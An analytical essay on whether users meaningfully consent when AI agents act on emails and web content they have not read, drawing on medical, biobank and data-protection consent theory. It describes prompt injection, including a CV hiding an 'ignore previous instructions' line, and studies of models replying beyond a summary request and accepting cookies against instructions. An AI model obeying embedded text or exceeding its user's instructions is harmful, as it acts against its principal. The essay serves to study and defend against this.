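# What a user can meaningfully consent to when an AI agent acts on content the user has not seen

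## How unseen content shapes what an agent does

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by reading content, such as emails and web pages, and taking actions, such as filling in forms, sending messages and paying bills. The user describes a task in a sentence or two and then turns to something else. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines this kind of delegation as the transfer to a system of the authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. In law, the person an agent acts for is called the principal. With AI agents, the principal is usually the user. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent.

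The user agrees at the start, but much of what will steer the agent comes later, in emails, pages and files that the user has not read and that in some cases nobody has written yet. This raises the question of what the user has agreed to. Medical researchers have faced a version of this question because people who donate tissue also agree to uses that nobody can yet describe. Lawyers have faced another because people have long acted through employees and brokers.

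### Ana's refunds

Ana handles travel claims for a university department. She tells her agent to go through her inbox and settle the travel refunds. In one email, which Ana has not read, the sender asks for a refund and writes that it "has been approved by the department head". This example comes from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026). It is interesting because the email looks entirely ordinary, and the claim of approval may well be true.

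In Ana's short instruction, "settle" could mean paying every claim that looks complete, paying the easy ones and setting the rest aside, or only preparing the paperwork. She has not decided which, because she has not read the emails and has not had to choose. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that users often delegate in this casual and ambiguous way, and developers design their models to handle it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a March 2026 account of the rules the company writes for its models' behaviour, says that a model working as an agent has to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. At this point Ana knows her own words and roughly what refund emails tend to look like.

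When Ana set up the agent, she gave it permission to read her mail, send replies and submit payments in the department's finance system. These permissions determine what the software can do in her name, but not which refunds she wants paid. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep those two matters separate. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat how closely a user watches an agent as a design decision, independent of the agent's abilities. They rank agents by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. One agent might stop before every payment while another with the same tools makes them all without stopping. If Ana's agent doesn't stop, she knows what kinds of actions it can take but not which specific actions it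 takes.

Once the agent opens the mail, it has information that Ana lacks. When it reaches the email about the approved refund, it could pay, write to the department head to ask, or leave the claim for Ana. Her instruction does not cover this choice. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for good judgment in such gaps, along with faithfulness to what the human intended. That guidance is sensible, but it leaves the decision with the model, and Ana does not know there is a decision to make.

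Models can also overstep an instruction that does address the point. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian constructed 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed only in one clause, in which the sender either claimed some prior authority for a request or made no such claim. They gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta. When the user had asked only for a summary, the model still replied to 54% of the emails with the claim and just under 50% of those without it. When the user had asked for replies, it sent them more than 97% of the time. The user's wording affected the model's behavior much more than the claim of authority did, but even an ordinary email led the model to do more than the user had asked about half the time.

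Ana's agent makes the payment and emails the claimant to confirm it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes both sending an external email and executing a financial trade as irreversible, whereas a draft harms no one until it is sent. Ana still knows nothing about the payment or the email. She would know a little more if the agent had shown her an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Even then, she might have seen a name and an amount but not the sentence that led the agent to pay.

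Finally, Ana gets a report that seven refunds were settled. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out that a human supervisor may see only this final output when the event that mattered happened several steps earlier. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) complain that users of current agents cannot inspect planned actions beforehand, set permissions for each action, or review a structured log of what the agent did and why. OpenClaw, the agent they studied, did show its actions and reasoning in a chat window. Ana could perhaps also find the sentence about the department head if she looked, but the report gives her no reason to look.

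### Influence she wants and influence she would reject

Most of what the agent takes from the inbox is information it needs for the task, such as travel dates, amounts, receipts and account numbers. The inbox also contains instructions from other people that Ana would want the agent to follow. A colleague asks it to hold a claim until the hotel receipt arrives, and the finance office writes that claims from this month on must go on a new form.

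The rest is influence the user would reject if she saw it. The simplest case is a false claim, such as a sender writing that the department head approved a refund when that never happened. Manipulative page design is subtler. An agent checking a fare might visit a booking site whose owner has made the most expensive ticket look like the only one left. Jenkins and colleagues define manipulation as covertly undermining someone's decision-making, in contrast to persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's capacity to deliberate, and coercion, which restricts the acceptable alternatives. They count advertisers, platform operators and tool providers among those who can shape an agent's behaviour through default settings and commercial incentives, without attacking anyone.

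Security researchers worry most about prompt injection, which is text that someone places in content to make an AI agent do something its user did not ask for. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

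A claimant who lies about an approval, unlike the candidate, gives the agent no command. An agent that pays is following Ana's instruction, but on a false premise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that separating instructions from data could stop a large class of prompt injections, but that bad data can still corrupt what an agent does even when it obeys only its user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the term "prompt injection" to false context, because the liar and the person who plants hidden commands both supply something untrue that would make the action appropriate if it were true. A user who has heard that web pages can hide commands may still not know that her agent can believe a plausible but false message from a colleague.

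As *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, a language model receives the user's instructions and the text of the emails as a single sequence and processes all of it in the same way. The model predicts what text should come next, so it has no built-in way to distinguish text it should obey from text it should only read. Training can make a model favour its user's instructions, but attacks still succeed at measurable rates, and some researchers argue that no defence will stop them all.

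Ana delegates because she wants the facts and the reasonable requests to reach the agent without passing through her first. She could protect herself completely from liars by telling the agent to act on nothing it reads, but then it would settle no refunds. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise this objection to defences that cut an agent off from outside content. Such defences would also block the refund that the department head really did approve. The agent needs the sentence in the email if it is true, and Ana would not want it to influence the agent if it is false, but the wording is the same either way.

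### What makes consent valid, and what it covers

Medical ethics has the most developed account of consent. In the basic form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one party consents to another's doing something under a certain description of the act. The description matters for Ana because "paying a refund" and "paying a refund that nobody approved" may describe the same payment.

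Valid consent has four standard conditions. The person must be competent to decide. She must decide voluntarily, and so without coercion, which is roughly a threat to leave her seriously worse off unless she agrees. Someone must have disclosed the relevant facts to her, and she must have understood them. Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that a person must understand what she is authorising, as well as being competent and deciding voluntarily.

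Ana is competent, and she acts voluntarily unless her employer has forced the agent on her. The problem is disclosure. The provider can tell her that the agent reads her mail and that an email may mislead it, but it cannot tell her about this email, which it has not seen either. This gap differs from concealment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ethicists generally accept that a patient can give informed consent when side effects are unknown only because research into them is at an early stage. The comparison with medicine is slightly too favorable to the provider, because nobody knows the side effects of a new drug, whereas somebody does know whether the department head approved the refund, and a phone call would settle it.

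In addition to these conditions, consent has a scope, which is the set of acts it covers. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives the example of an owner who tells a friend that he may stay in her summer home while she is away. She has clearly consented to something, but it is less clear whether he may bring his partner or his dog.

A person can set the scope of their consent without knowing in advance each act it will cover. In *The Scope of Consent*, an essay that shares its title with Dougherty's book, Manson (2018) observes that people always consent to types of act, and that there are always many details they don't know. Someone who lends a car does not know where the borrower will turn left. A shopper who asks for five red apples leaves open which ones, but has not asked for green ones. By this reasoning, Ana's agreement is not defective merely because she had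 not read the emails. It leaves open which refunds the agent pays, but it plainly does not cover forwarding her mail to a stranger.

It is harder to say whether Ana's consent covers a payment made on a false approval. Manson imagines a patient who lets a clinician take blood with a syringe that happens to come from Scotland. She permits this without knowing where the syringe came from, because no norm forbids Scottish syringes and so its origin makes no difference to what she has allowed. Approval does make a difference, because Ana's department lets her pay only approved refunds.

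Philosophers disagree about what fixes the scope of consent. If the consenter's intentions fix it, the unapproved refund falls outside the scope, since Ana never meant to permit it. Dougherty thinks scope depends on what the available evidence suggests she meant to permit, together with any evidence the other party had a duty to gather. On that view, the answer depends largely on whether anyone should have checked with the department head before paying. Woodard objects that this standard is very demanding and gives little guidance in messy real cases, where people disagree about what was reasonable, and an inbox full of half-documented travel claims is such a case.

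### Consenting, authorising, accepting a risk, answering for the result

Even with scope settled, "Ana agreed" can mean several things. Ana authorised the agent to choose which claims to pay within whatever limits she had conveyed. If she had opened the claim, looked at the amount and clicked "pay", she would have consented to a specific act. Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* describes an analysis by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress in which authorisation is the last of seven elements. The patient gives it after someone has recommended a plan and the patient has understood it and decided in its favour, whereas Ana gave hers before there was a plan.

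She may also have accepted the risk that an email could mislead her agent, because doing the refunds by hand takes most of a Friday. Accepting that risk does not mean she permits the deception, just as a cyclist who rides in traffic does not permit drivers to hit her.

Responsibility is a separate matter from consent. The department might ask Ana to cover the loss whatever she consented to, or the provider might owe the money under a law she has never heard of. Blame depends more on what a person knew than liability does. In one of Manson's cases, a woman switches on her bedroom light, unaware that a terrorist has wired the switch to a bomb under a school. Her act kills people, but she is not to blame. Tomašev and colleagues also list authority, responsibility and accountability separately among the things that delegation has to assign, and they add an assessment of risk.

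One click on "Allow" can be mistaken for several kinds of agreement at once. Jenkins and colleagues attribute part of this problem to consent mechanisms that treat agreement as something one person gives once, to one service, for a stated purpose. They describe an agent that gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to book a table, fails to get one and tries another restaurant. The first restaurant keeps the address. The user authorised the agent to choose a restaurant and may have accepted that it would share some personal details, but she never consented to the first restaurant having her address.

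People hold five main views about what an agreement like Ana's covers. The strictest is that a person consents only to particular acts she knew about, so Ana never consented to the payment. Others reply that she can consent to having an agent choose for her, and so to choices she will not see, provided the limits are clear. Under agency law, the answer depends on what her agent could reasonably believe she wanted, given what she had conveyed to it. Many designers would rather have the agent check with her before each step that has real consequences. Some people would rely less on her consent and more on the duties of the provider, which built the agent and knows far better than Ana how an email can mislead it.

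## The view that consent must be to a particular, known act

On the strictest view, Ana did not consent to any payment her agent made because of an email she had not read. She asked the agent to settle the refunds, but she never agreed to pay a particular person a particular sum because he wrote that the department head had approved it.

The idea comes from medical ethics. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp described informed consent as autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorises someone to do something, substantially understands what she is authorising, and is free of control by others. They distinguished this from institutional consent, which a hospital has once the patient signs the right form, whether or not she understands it. Ana's click on "Allow" was institutional consent. She did not autonomously authorise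 the payment, because she had no understanding of it.

*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* draws on their account. People have a protected sphere around their bodies and property, and valid consent to a specific action lifts the protection only as far as that action requires. A patient who agrees to a blood test permits the nurse to put a needle in her arm but not to give her a vaccine.

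O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, gives a logical reason why consent is so narrow. Consent, like belief, is always directed at some description. Someone can believe that the man at the door is a plumber without believing that he is a burglar, even if he is both. Similarly, consent to a proposal does not automatically carry over to its consequences or its more specific aspects. In O'Neill's example, a patient who agrees to a genetic test without knowing what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news. Ana agreed to "settling the travel refunds". Paying a claim that nobody approved is a more specific aspect of what the agent did under that description, so by O'Neill's reasoning her consent does not cover it.

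*Patients' Consent to Operations* (1896) reports the case of Beatty v. Cullingworth, in which a surgeon removed both of a patient's ovaries although only one was known beforehand to be diseased. She sued, saying she had not consented. He replied that she had left the operation to him and that what he did was necessary. He won, and the journal congratulated him, noting that surgeons often cannot tell what condition the organs are in until they operate. Like Ana's agent, Cullingworth found something the person he was acting for had not seen, and he decided for her. A defender of the strict view would say he should have closed the wound and asked her when she woke. Medical ethics has since moved in that direction. According to *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a change in circumstances can void a patient's consent unless someone tells her about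 the change and obtains her approval.

### When the information does not exist yet

Cullingworth could at least have described the possibilities in advance, but biobanks often can't. They store tissue and health data, sometimes for decades, for researchers who have not yet planned their studies. They therefore cannot ask donors for specific consent, which is consent to one described study. Most biobanks ask for broad consent instead. Unlike blanket consent, which has no limits, broad consent covers a range of later research within stated limits and under oversight, for example cancer research that an ethics committee has approved.

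Allen, Joly and Granados Moreno (2013), in *Data Sharing, Biobanks and Informed Consent*, set out the main argument against broad consent, citing the health lawyer Timothy Caulfield. Someone who joins an ordinary study learns who is running it, what it is for, and what its risks and likely results are. A biobank that shares its data openly cannot tell donors these things, however clear its consent form, because the researchers don't know them either at the time of recruitment. Caulfield and Murdoch (2017), in *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, observe that the United States endorsed broad consent for some research in 2017 without resolving this difficulty.

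Supporters of broad consent usually answer that the research is valuable and the risk to donors low. In *Broad consent in biobanking* (2009), Caulfield and Kaye conclude that neither of these reasons, nor the cost of asking donors again, is enough on its own to justify abandoning traditional consent. None of them makes the donor better informed, though they may be good reasons to use the tissue. In *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* (2009), Hofmann considers the usual safeguards of secure data handling, a right to withdraw and ethics review. He argues that the criteria for broad consent either are too restrictive to permit any research or fail to deal with the serious problems. He does not conclude that people cannot authorise future research on their tissue, however, and others, such as Mark Sheehan, have defended broad consent as a form of informed consent.

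Patients have mixed feelings about this view. For *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025), van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues interviewed 13 members and 9 representatives of German patient organisations. The interviewees generally wanted researchers to use patients' data, and twelve spoke in favour of broad consent. When they went into detail, however, most did not want to agree without knowing the purpose, direction or outcome of the research. One member was reluctant to release data "for all eternity with an unknown destination". One representative said consent is effective only if the patient has had reliable information beforehand, and another proposed renewing broad consent every five years.

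Twenty-two people are too few to represent patients in general. The members all came from organisations that run their own data registries, which the researchers thought would, if anything, make them more favourable to broad consent. Still, the interviews support the strict view less than they first seem to, because what these patients missed most was a defined purpose. Ana knows that her agent's purpose is to settle travel refunds, but she doesn't know what it will find and do along the way.

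An experiment on egg donation also suggests that people are less strict. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026), participants rated a woman's consent on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when the information was broad and 4.87 when she had received none. Although ratings were lower when she had less information, participants still accepted her consent as valid when the information was broad.

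### The European standard

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is closer to the strict view. It requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent only has to be specific to a purpose, though, and one purpose can cover many acts. A customer who lets a shop analyse her visits to its website has agreed to thousands of operations on her data that she will never hear about. But the shop may not use her consent for a new purpose later.

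Legal scholars disagree about whether broad consent can meet this standard, according to *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022). One of the regulation's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, allows consent to "certain areas of scientific research", and *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026) treats this as tolerance of broad consent. *Open consent, biobanking and data protection law* (Hallinan and Friedewald, 2015) also sets out the argument that lawmakers required consent to be so specific because they had in mind settings where the consent procedure itself puts people at risk, and that biobanks pose much less of that risk. Even if this is right, it doesn't support broad consent given by a quick click on a company's website.

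Ana's agent will run into such companies. It might look up a hotel's prices to check a claim, and the hotel's website might show a dialog asking to set cookies, small files that can let advertisers recognise a visitor from one site to the next. European cookie rules use the GDPR's definition of consent. The dialog is meant to find out what Ana wants, but her agent answers it.

### Agents that accept cookies

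Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, measured how agents answer cookie dialogs. They built mock websites that recorded what happened when a dialog blocked the page as soon as it loaded. The agents controlled a real browser through the browser-use framework and had tasks involving weather, shopping, social feeds or a minimal page. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine dialog designs. Some agents received only the task, some were also told "You MUST deny all cookies for user privacy", and others received the task framed as an emergency. The researchers ran 24,120 trials in total.

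Without a privacy instruction, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they explicitly answered the dialog (5,213 of 6,169). When told to deny them, they still accepted in 14.4% of such trials (917 of 6,351). These figures exclude trials without an explicit answer, so the share of all trials that ended in acceptance was lower.

The instruction worked much better on some models than on others. Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate fell from 88.1% to 1.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 98.0% to 46.7%. The other three models accepted between 2.7% and 8.0% of the time with the instruction.

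The design of the dialog mattered more than the choice of model. When the agents had no privacy instruction, Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.64 for design and 0.26 for model.

| Design of the dialog | Accepted, no instruction | Accepted, told to deny all |
|---|---|---|
| No decline button | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Pre-checked options | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative language | 98.6% | 12.1% |
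| Highlighted "accept" | 95.1% | 13.6% |
| Tricolor | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| Control | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| Invisible label | 90.1% | 4.6% |
| Highlighted "decline" | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Consequence banner | 24.6% | 2.8% |

An agent told to deny all cookies and find the weather may be unable to do both if the dialog has no button for declining, which explains some of the disobedience. But agents with the same instructions accepted cookies 13.6% of the time when the site merely highlighted the "accept" button. Website owners developed these tricks to steer people, and they also work on agents.

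Saito and colleagues call the result "invisible consent" because the user has no real opportunity to notice the decision, think about it or step in. Kataiwa, one of the lead researchers, gives the strictest version of this view in a Japanese essay, *AIと共生するためのポストヒューマニズムデザイン* (2026). Kataiwa argues that the agent's answer is not consent even if it happens to be the one the user would have wanted, because consent is a process in which the person takes part at the moment of decision. Tracking systems often treat the agent's click as authorisation anyway, even if it is legally invalid.

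It is hard to know how far the numbers apply to ordinary browsing. The dialog always blocked the page on the mock sites, while many real banners appear at the bottom of the screen. All the trials used one framework, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial agents on a mock shoe shop with three kinds of cookie banner. When the banner left the prices visible, only Browser Use accepted the cookies, and only in one of its two versions, because of a browser extension that was on by default. When the banner blocked the page until the visitor answered, four of the eight accepted. Two others rejected the cookies, Perplexity's Comet blocked the banner, and Google's Project Mariner asked the user how to proceed. The 84.5% is therefore probably due in large part to the choice of dialogs that block the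 page. It was also measured on agents with little protection built around them.

### How specific is specific enough?

Even if the strict view is right about cookies and refunds, it has trouble with ordinary medicine, where a patient never knows every detail, such as where the syringe came from. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that informed consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit. If valid consent required a complete description, nobody would have validly consented to an operation. A defender of the strict view must therefore allow some details to remain unknown, and explain why the details of Ana's refunds cannot be among them.

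O'Neill's earlier argument about descriptions, which seemed to support the strict view, makes this problem worse. If consent does not extend to the more specific aspects of an act, it does not cover most of what any surgeon does. O'Neill accepts this and concludes that "rather little can be legitimated by appeal to consent". Her remedy is trustworthy institutions and simple ways for people to check that what happened is what they agreed to. On this account, Ana's consent would have justified very little even if she had read the emails first.

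Manson and O'Neill also deny that more specific consent is always ethically better. One reason to agree with them is that people who must repeatedly review similar information may stop paying attention and consent out of habit, which Wiertz and Boldt call consent fatigue. A user who approves her fortieth refund this way has seen the act, but she may understand it less well than a user who thought carefully about a general instruction.

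The other objection is that the strict view rules out delegation that people have good reason to want. Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, notes that nobody can realistically read every privacy policy, and that many people with little time or motivation would prefer to automate their consent choices entirely. Kataiwa argues that if an agent visits a hundred websites and the user checks every choice it made, she might as well not have delegated, but if she doesn't check, consents she never sees accumulate. Renewing Ana's consent before each payment would satisfy the strict view, but it would give her back much of the work.

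A defender could reply that the view forbids nothing. Ana may use the agent and take responsibility for the results, as long as nobody claims that she consented to each of them. This reply is consistent, but it describes ordinary life oddly, because it implies that a manager who tells her assistant to deal with the post has not consented to the assistant answering any of the letters.

### Facts that would have changed her decision

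A better reply for the strict view is to require that a person know only the facts that would change her decision. She would then need to know about a substantial risk of paralysis, but not where the syringe came from. Courts have drawn a similar line. According to *Liberalizing consent*, India's Supreme Court held that a doctor must give the patient enough information for a balanced judgment, including the substantial risks and any alternatives, but need not explain remote or theoretical risks.

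Such facts need not involve harm to the person deciding. Some defenders of broad consent argue that a donor's main risk is a leak of her data, which depends on the biobank's security and hardly at all on the study. Wiertz and Boldt answer that donors may also care which research they are supporting. Caulfield and Murdoch cite a 2016 study in which 68% of people were willing to give blanket consent for research on their specimens, but only 55% if companies might patent and profit from the results. The relevant facts therefore vary from person to person, since the prospect of profit changed the answer for some people but not for most. *To Consent or Not to Consent to Screening, That Is the Question* describes a subjective standard, under which disclosure should fit the individual's preferences.

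Many people would have accepted the cookies themselves, so the agent's choice changed nothing they cared about. Someone who has told her agent to deny all cookies has shown that she cares. The 14.4% cookie result is therefore much stronger evidence of missing consent than the 84.5% result. Under the GDPR, however, even a correct guess is not enough, because consent requires the person to indicate what they want.

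Suppose six of the seven refunds that Ana's agent settled came with receipts and proper approval. Ana would have paid all six if she had read the emails, so on this revised view it doesn't matter that she hadn't.

The sender of the seventh claim wrote that the department head had approved it. If that was false, Ana would have refused to pay had she known, so she did not consent to the payment. If it was true, nothing in the email would have changed her decision, so she did consent. But then her consent depends on a fact neither she nor the agent knew when the money went out. The agent could do exactly the same thing on two Fridays and have her consent on only one of them.

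It seems better to ask what Ana would have done with the information in the inbox. The only evidence of approval in the email is the claimant's own word. If Ana would have phoned the department head before paying, the lack of other evidence would have changed her decision, so she did not consent to immediate payment, even if the approval turns out to be real. If she routinely takes colleagues at their word, she did consent. This test is also easier for the agent to use, because it can see that the approval is unsupported without working out whether it is real.

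The revised view is much more plausible than the original but abandons much of it. Ana no longer has to know about each act or, as Kataiwa required, take part at the moment of decision. The revised view also requires more of the agent than the medical rule requires of a surgeon, who can ask the patient beforehand what matters to her. Ana may never have considered whether she would accept a claimant's word that approval was given, and the agent cannot tell from her instruction to settle the refunds.

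## The view that one can consent to a chooser instead of a choice

Ana never decided whether a claimant's word was good enough evidence of approval. On the strict view this is a serious problem, because nobody can say whether she knew the facts that would have mattered to her. But she may have handed that decision to the agent along with the rest of the job, and so perhaps didn't have to make it herself.

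The ethicist Mark Sheehan has defended broad consent along these lines since 2011. His example is a diner who asks a friend to order for her in a restaurant. She may not have looked at the menu, and she finds out what she is having when it arrives, but her friend has still ordered it with her consent.

In *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) point out that people routinely make decisions that limit their later choices or pass those choices to someone else. Marriage, for example, commits a couple to an uncertain future but can still be an autonomous choice. Sheehan and colleagues call the belief that only specific consent can be valid "the fallacy of specific consent".

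Valid consent has to be informed, but on this view the information a person needs depends on what she is choosing, so she may not need to know about each act she permits. A diner choosing her own meal needs to know about the dishes, but if she chooses a friend to order for her, she needs to know how the friend will go about it, what values will guide the choice and what it is supposed to achieve. She wants to be sure that her friend remembers her nut allergy and wants her to enjoy her dinner, and she can't learn either from the menu.

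This makes the view more demanding than it may look. A diner who lets a stranger order for her knows too little about the stranger to consent meaningfully, even if the stranger happens to pick her favourite dish.

O'Neill could object that the diner agreed to "whatever my friend orders" and not to fish, since consenting to something does not mean consenting to its more specific aspects. That may be right about the description she agreed to. But she has no complaint against her friend about the fish, and people care whether she consented largely because consent removes such complaints.

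### Why broad consent is not blanket consent

A person who consents to a chooser still consents only within limits. A diner who tells a friend "order me whatever you like" has not agreed to a dish full of nuts or a very expensive bottle of wine. Friends understand these limits without discussing them, but biobank donors and researchers are strangers, so somebody has to write the limits down.

*Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris et al., 2019) explains that under broad consent, the biobank states these limits when donors enrol and tells them how it is run.

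In Sheehan and colleagues' more detailed account, researchers write a protocol that sets out the general purpose of the data and how they will store and use it. A governance body administers the protocol and decides who gets access, guided by the original purpose. Independent experts, patient representatives and members of the public take part. Donors can withdraw on terms they learn at the start, which may mean removing everything or only stopping future uses. In special circumstances, such as a change in who may have the data, the governance body may ask donors to consent again.

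These safeguards reduce the risk of harm, but they are also what the donor consents to. Without a stated purpose or a reviewing body, nobody could tell her how later choices will be made, so by Sheehan and colleagues' standard her consent would be uninformed. Broad consent differs from blanket consent because the donor knows something about how people will choose future studies, though she knows equally little about the particular studies in either case.

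Mikkelsen and colleagues give another reason to prefer information about the chooser. The donor's main risks, a data leak and research she objects to, depend more on how the biobank is run than on any particular study, so a detailed description of each study would mostly cover what matters less to those risks. They also think ordinary broad consent protects donors' values poorly, especially over many years, so they propose "deep" broad consent, with stronger ethical review and continuing communication with donors.

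### Consent based on trust

The diner knows her friend, but most donors will never meet the governance body, and many do not study the consent form. Kongsholm's thesis *Beyond "Good Governance"* (2017), which builds on interviews with researchers and biobank donors in rural Pakistan, cites studies from across the world in which patients based their decisions on trust in the doctor or researcher rather than on the information they received.

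In the same year she and Kappel asked whether consent based on trust is morally inferior to consent based on information. They tested it against four values that consent is meant to protect: autonomy, voluntariness, non-manipulation and non-exploitation. BioEdge's *Trust me, I'm a doctor* quotes their conclusion that, under appropriate conditions, trust can serve all four at least as well as information does.

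Their argument about autonomy appeals to consistency. People often do something because they trust the person who proposes it, even when they know few details and their own well-being is at stake. In the right circumstances, nobody thinks this imprudent, and people can reasonably expect things to turn out well. Consent to medical research shares the relevant features, so it should be judged the same way.

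The physician Matthew Cote disputes that last step in a comment on Segerdahl, in *Consent based on trust rather than information?* Patients trust a doctor to do what is best for them. A doctor recruiting for a trial cannot promise that, because the trial tests whether the treatment works and the doctor needs participants. Cote concedes that biobanks are a milder case because donors face little extra risk.

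Voluntariness seems the easiest of the four to defend. Someone who agrees out of trust can refuse as freely as someone who has read every page. A patient may feel unable to refuse because she fears losing her doctor's goodwill, but reading more would not remove that fear.

Manipulation is more worrying, because people check less when they trust. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* offers a test based on the idea that trust always depends on the trusted person being able to reveal both actions and motives without losing that trust. Suppose a doctor is paid for each patient she recruits. If her patients would stop trusting her if they knew, their consent fails the test, however accurate the leaflet was.

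Kongsholm argues in her thesis that the usual account of exploitation looks only at how researchers and participants share the harms and benefits, and so overlooks the social and cultural circumstances that make some people easy to exploit. Trust can be one of those circumstances, particularly where a village has one doctor. Informing patients offers limited protection here too, because a patient with nowhere else to go can understand the terms fully and still have to accept them.

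Kongsholm and Kappel add that the person or institution must have been shown to be trustworthy, and much of their argument rests on this condition. Martin (2023), in *Trustworthiness as information*, makes trustworthiness part of consent itself. He notes that people often delegate based on trust, not a description of what will happen, and concludes that someone's trustworthiness can be the information a person needs to understand what she is agreeing to. Israel (2024) argues that valid consent requires justified trust that the other party is able and willing to stay within the scope of the consent.

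Trust in a chooser also cannot make up for misunderstanding what one is delegating. *All you Need is Trust?* describes people who joined a genomic study in Sri Lanka. Some of them seem to have known that they did not fully understand the research and consented anyway, which is the same kind of choice the diner made. Others misunderstood what they were agreeing to, because they were mistaken about how they would benefit.

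### How people judged Jane's consent

*Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* reports an experiment that bears directly on Sheehan's view. The researchers recruited 300 people in the UK and kept the 225 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. Each read one of six versions of a short story about Jane, who wanted to donate her frozen eggs to research. The versions differed in how much Jane learned about the research and whether the donation eventually went ahead.

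Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that Jane's consent was valid, that it was sufficiently informed, and that her choice was free. The researchers averaged the three ratings and counted 5 or more as agreement. The average met that threshold when Jane had specific or broad information and fell just short when she had none.

| What Jane learned | Average rating | Agreed that her consent was valid |
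|---|---|---|
| Full details of the specific studies | 6.49 | 73 of 73 |
| The general area of research | 5.79 | 67 of 76 |
| Nothing about the research | 4.87 | 55 of 76 |

Some participants reasoned as Sheehan does, saying that Jane knew she was getting only broad information and could have refused. But nearly three quarters of the no-information group also called her consent valid, some because she had given it in writing. The researchers suggest that people may have two concepts of consent, a superficial one that requires only a "yes" and a deeper one that requires understanding. If many participants had the superficial one in mind, their approval of broad consent supports Sheehan less than it appears to.

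The lowest score is hard to interpret because the stories also differed in what Jane heard about approval. In the stories with broad or specific information, but not in the no-information story, she was told that the research was approved and so would be safe, fair and responsible. The lower score may therefore be due to the missing approval as much as to the missing description. That would fit Sheehan's view that donors should rely on review, but this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

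Participants then learned whether Jane's eggs had gone to research. They rated her autonomy at 5.46 on average when the eggs had, and at 3.96 when a technicality had forced her to discard them. In the second case, what Jane was told did not significantly affect how participants rated her autonomy. People apparently care a good deal about whether a consent process gets the person what she wanted, and getting what she wants is also the main reason Ana uses an agent.

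### What Ana would have to know

Ana knows the agent's goal well because she set it herself. Unless something redirects the agent, it is trying to settle her travel refunds.

Ana knows less about the agent's values. A careful assistant would rather keep an honest colleague waiting for a week than pay a claim nobody approved, while a more obliging one would rather pay. A diner learns such preferences about her friend over years of dinners. Ana could read the provider's published rules for its models, but a general call for good judgement doesn't tell her whether the agent will pay a half-documented claim. She could settle this herself by writing "pay only if you can find the approval from the department head", which would make her consent more meaningful than reading the first twenty emails would.

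Ana also needs to know how the agent chooses, though not the machine learning behind it. She should know that the agent may treat a statement that someone approved a claim as if it were the approval, and that text in an email can affect the agent like an instruction from her. She is unlikely to learn this by watching, because she can't see how the agent weighs a sentence. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that even software practitioners often understood agents mainly through what they could see.

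The limits are partly in place, because the purpose "travel refunds" excludes buying a laptop. But if the finance system lets the agent pay any sum to anyone, only the agent's judgement keeps it to that purpose. A ceiling on each payment and a fixed list of payees would be closer to a biobank's protocol, because they would limit payments whatever the agent came to believe.

Nobody obviously fills the role of the review committee. The provider tests its models before release, but for millions of tasks at once, and it is hardly independent. A second AI model could check each payment as it happens, but the same false email might cause it to make the same mistake. The department's finance office is the best candidate because it knows the rules and has no stake in the agent looking good. An ethics committee does most of its work before a study begins, and the finance office could likewise agree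 with Ana on what counts as approval before the agent pays anyone. If the office only looks at the accounts each quarter, it is auditing payments that the agent has already made without review.

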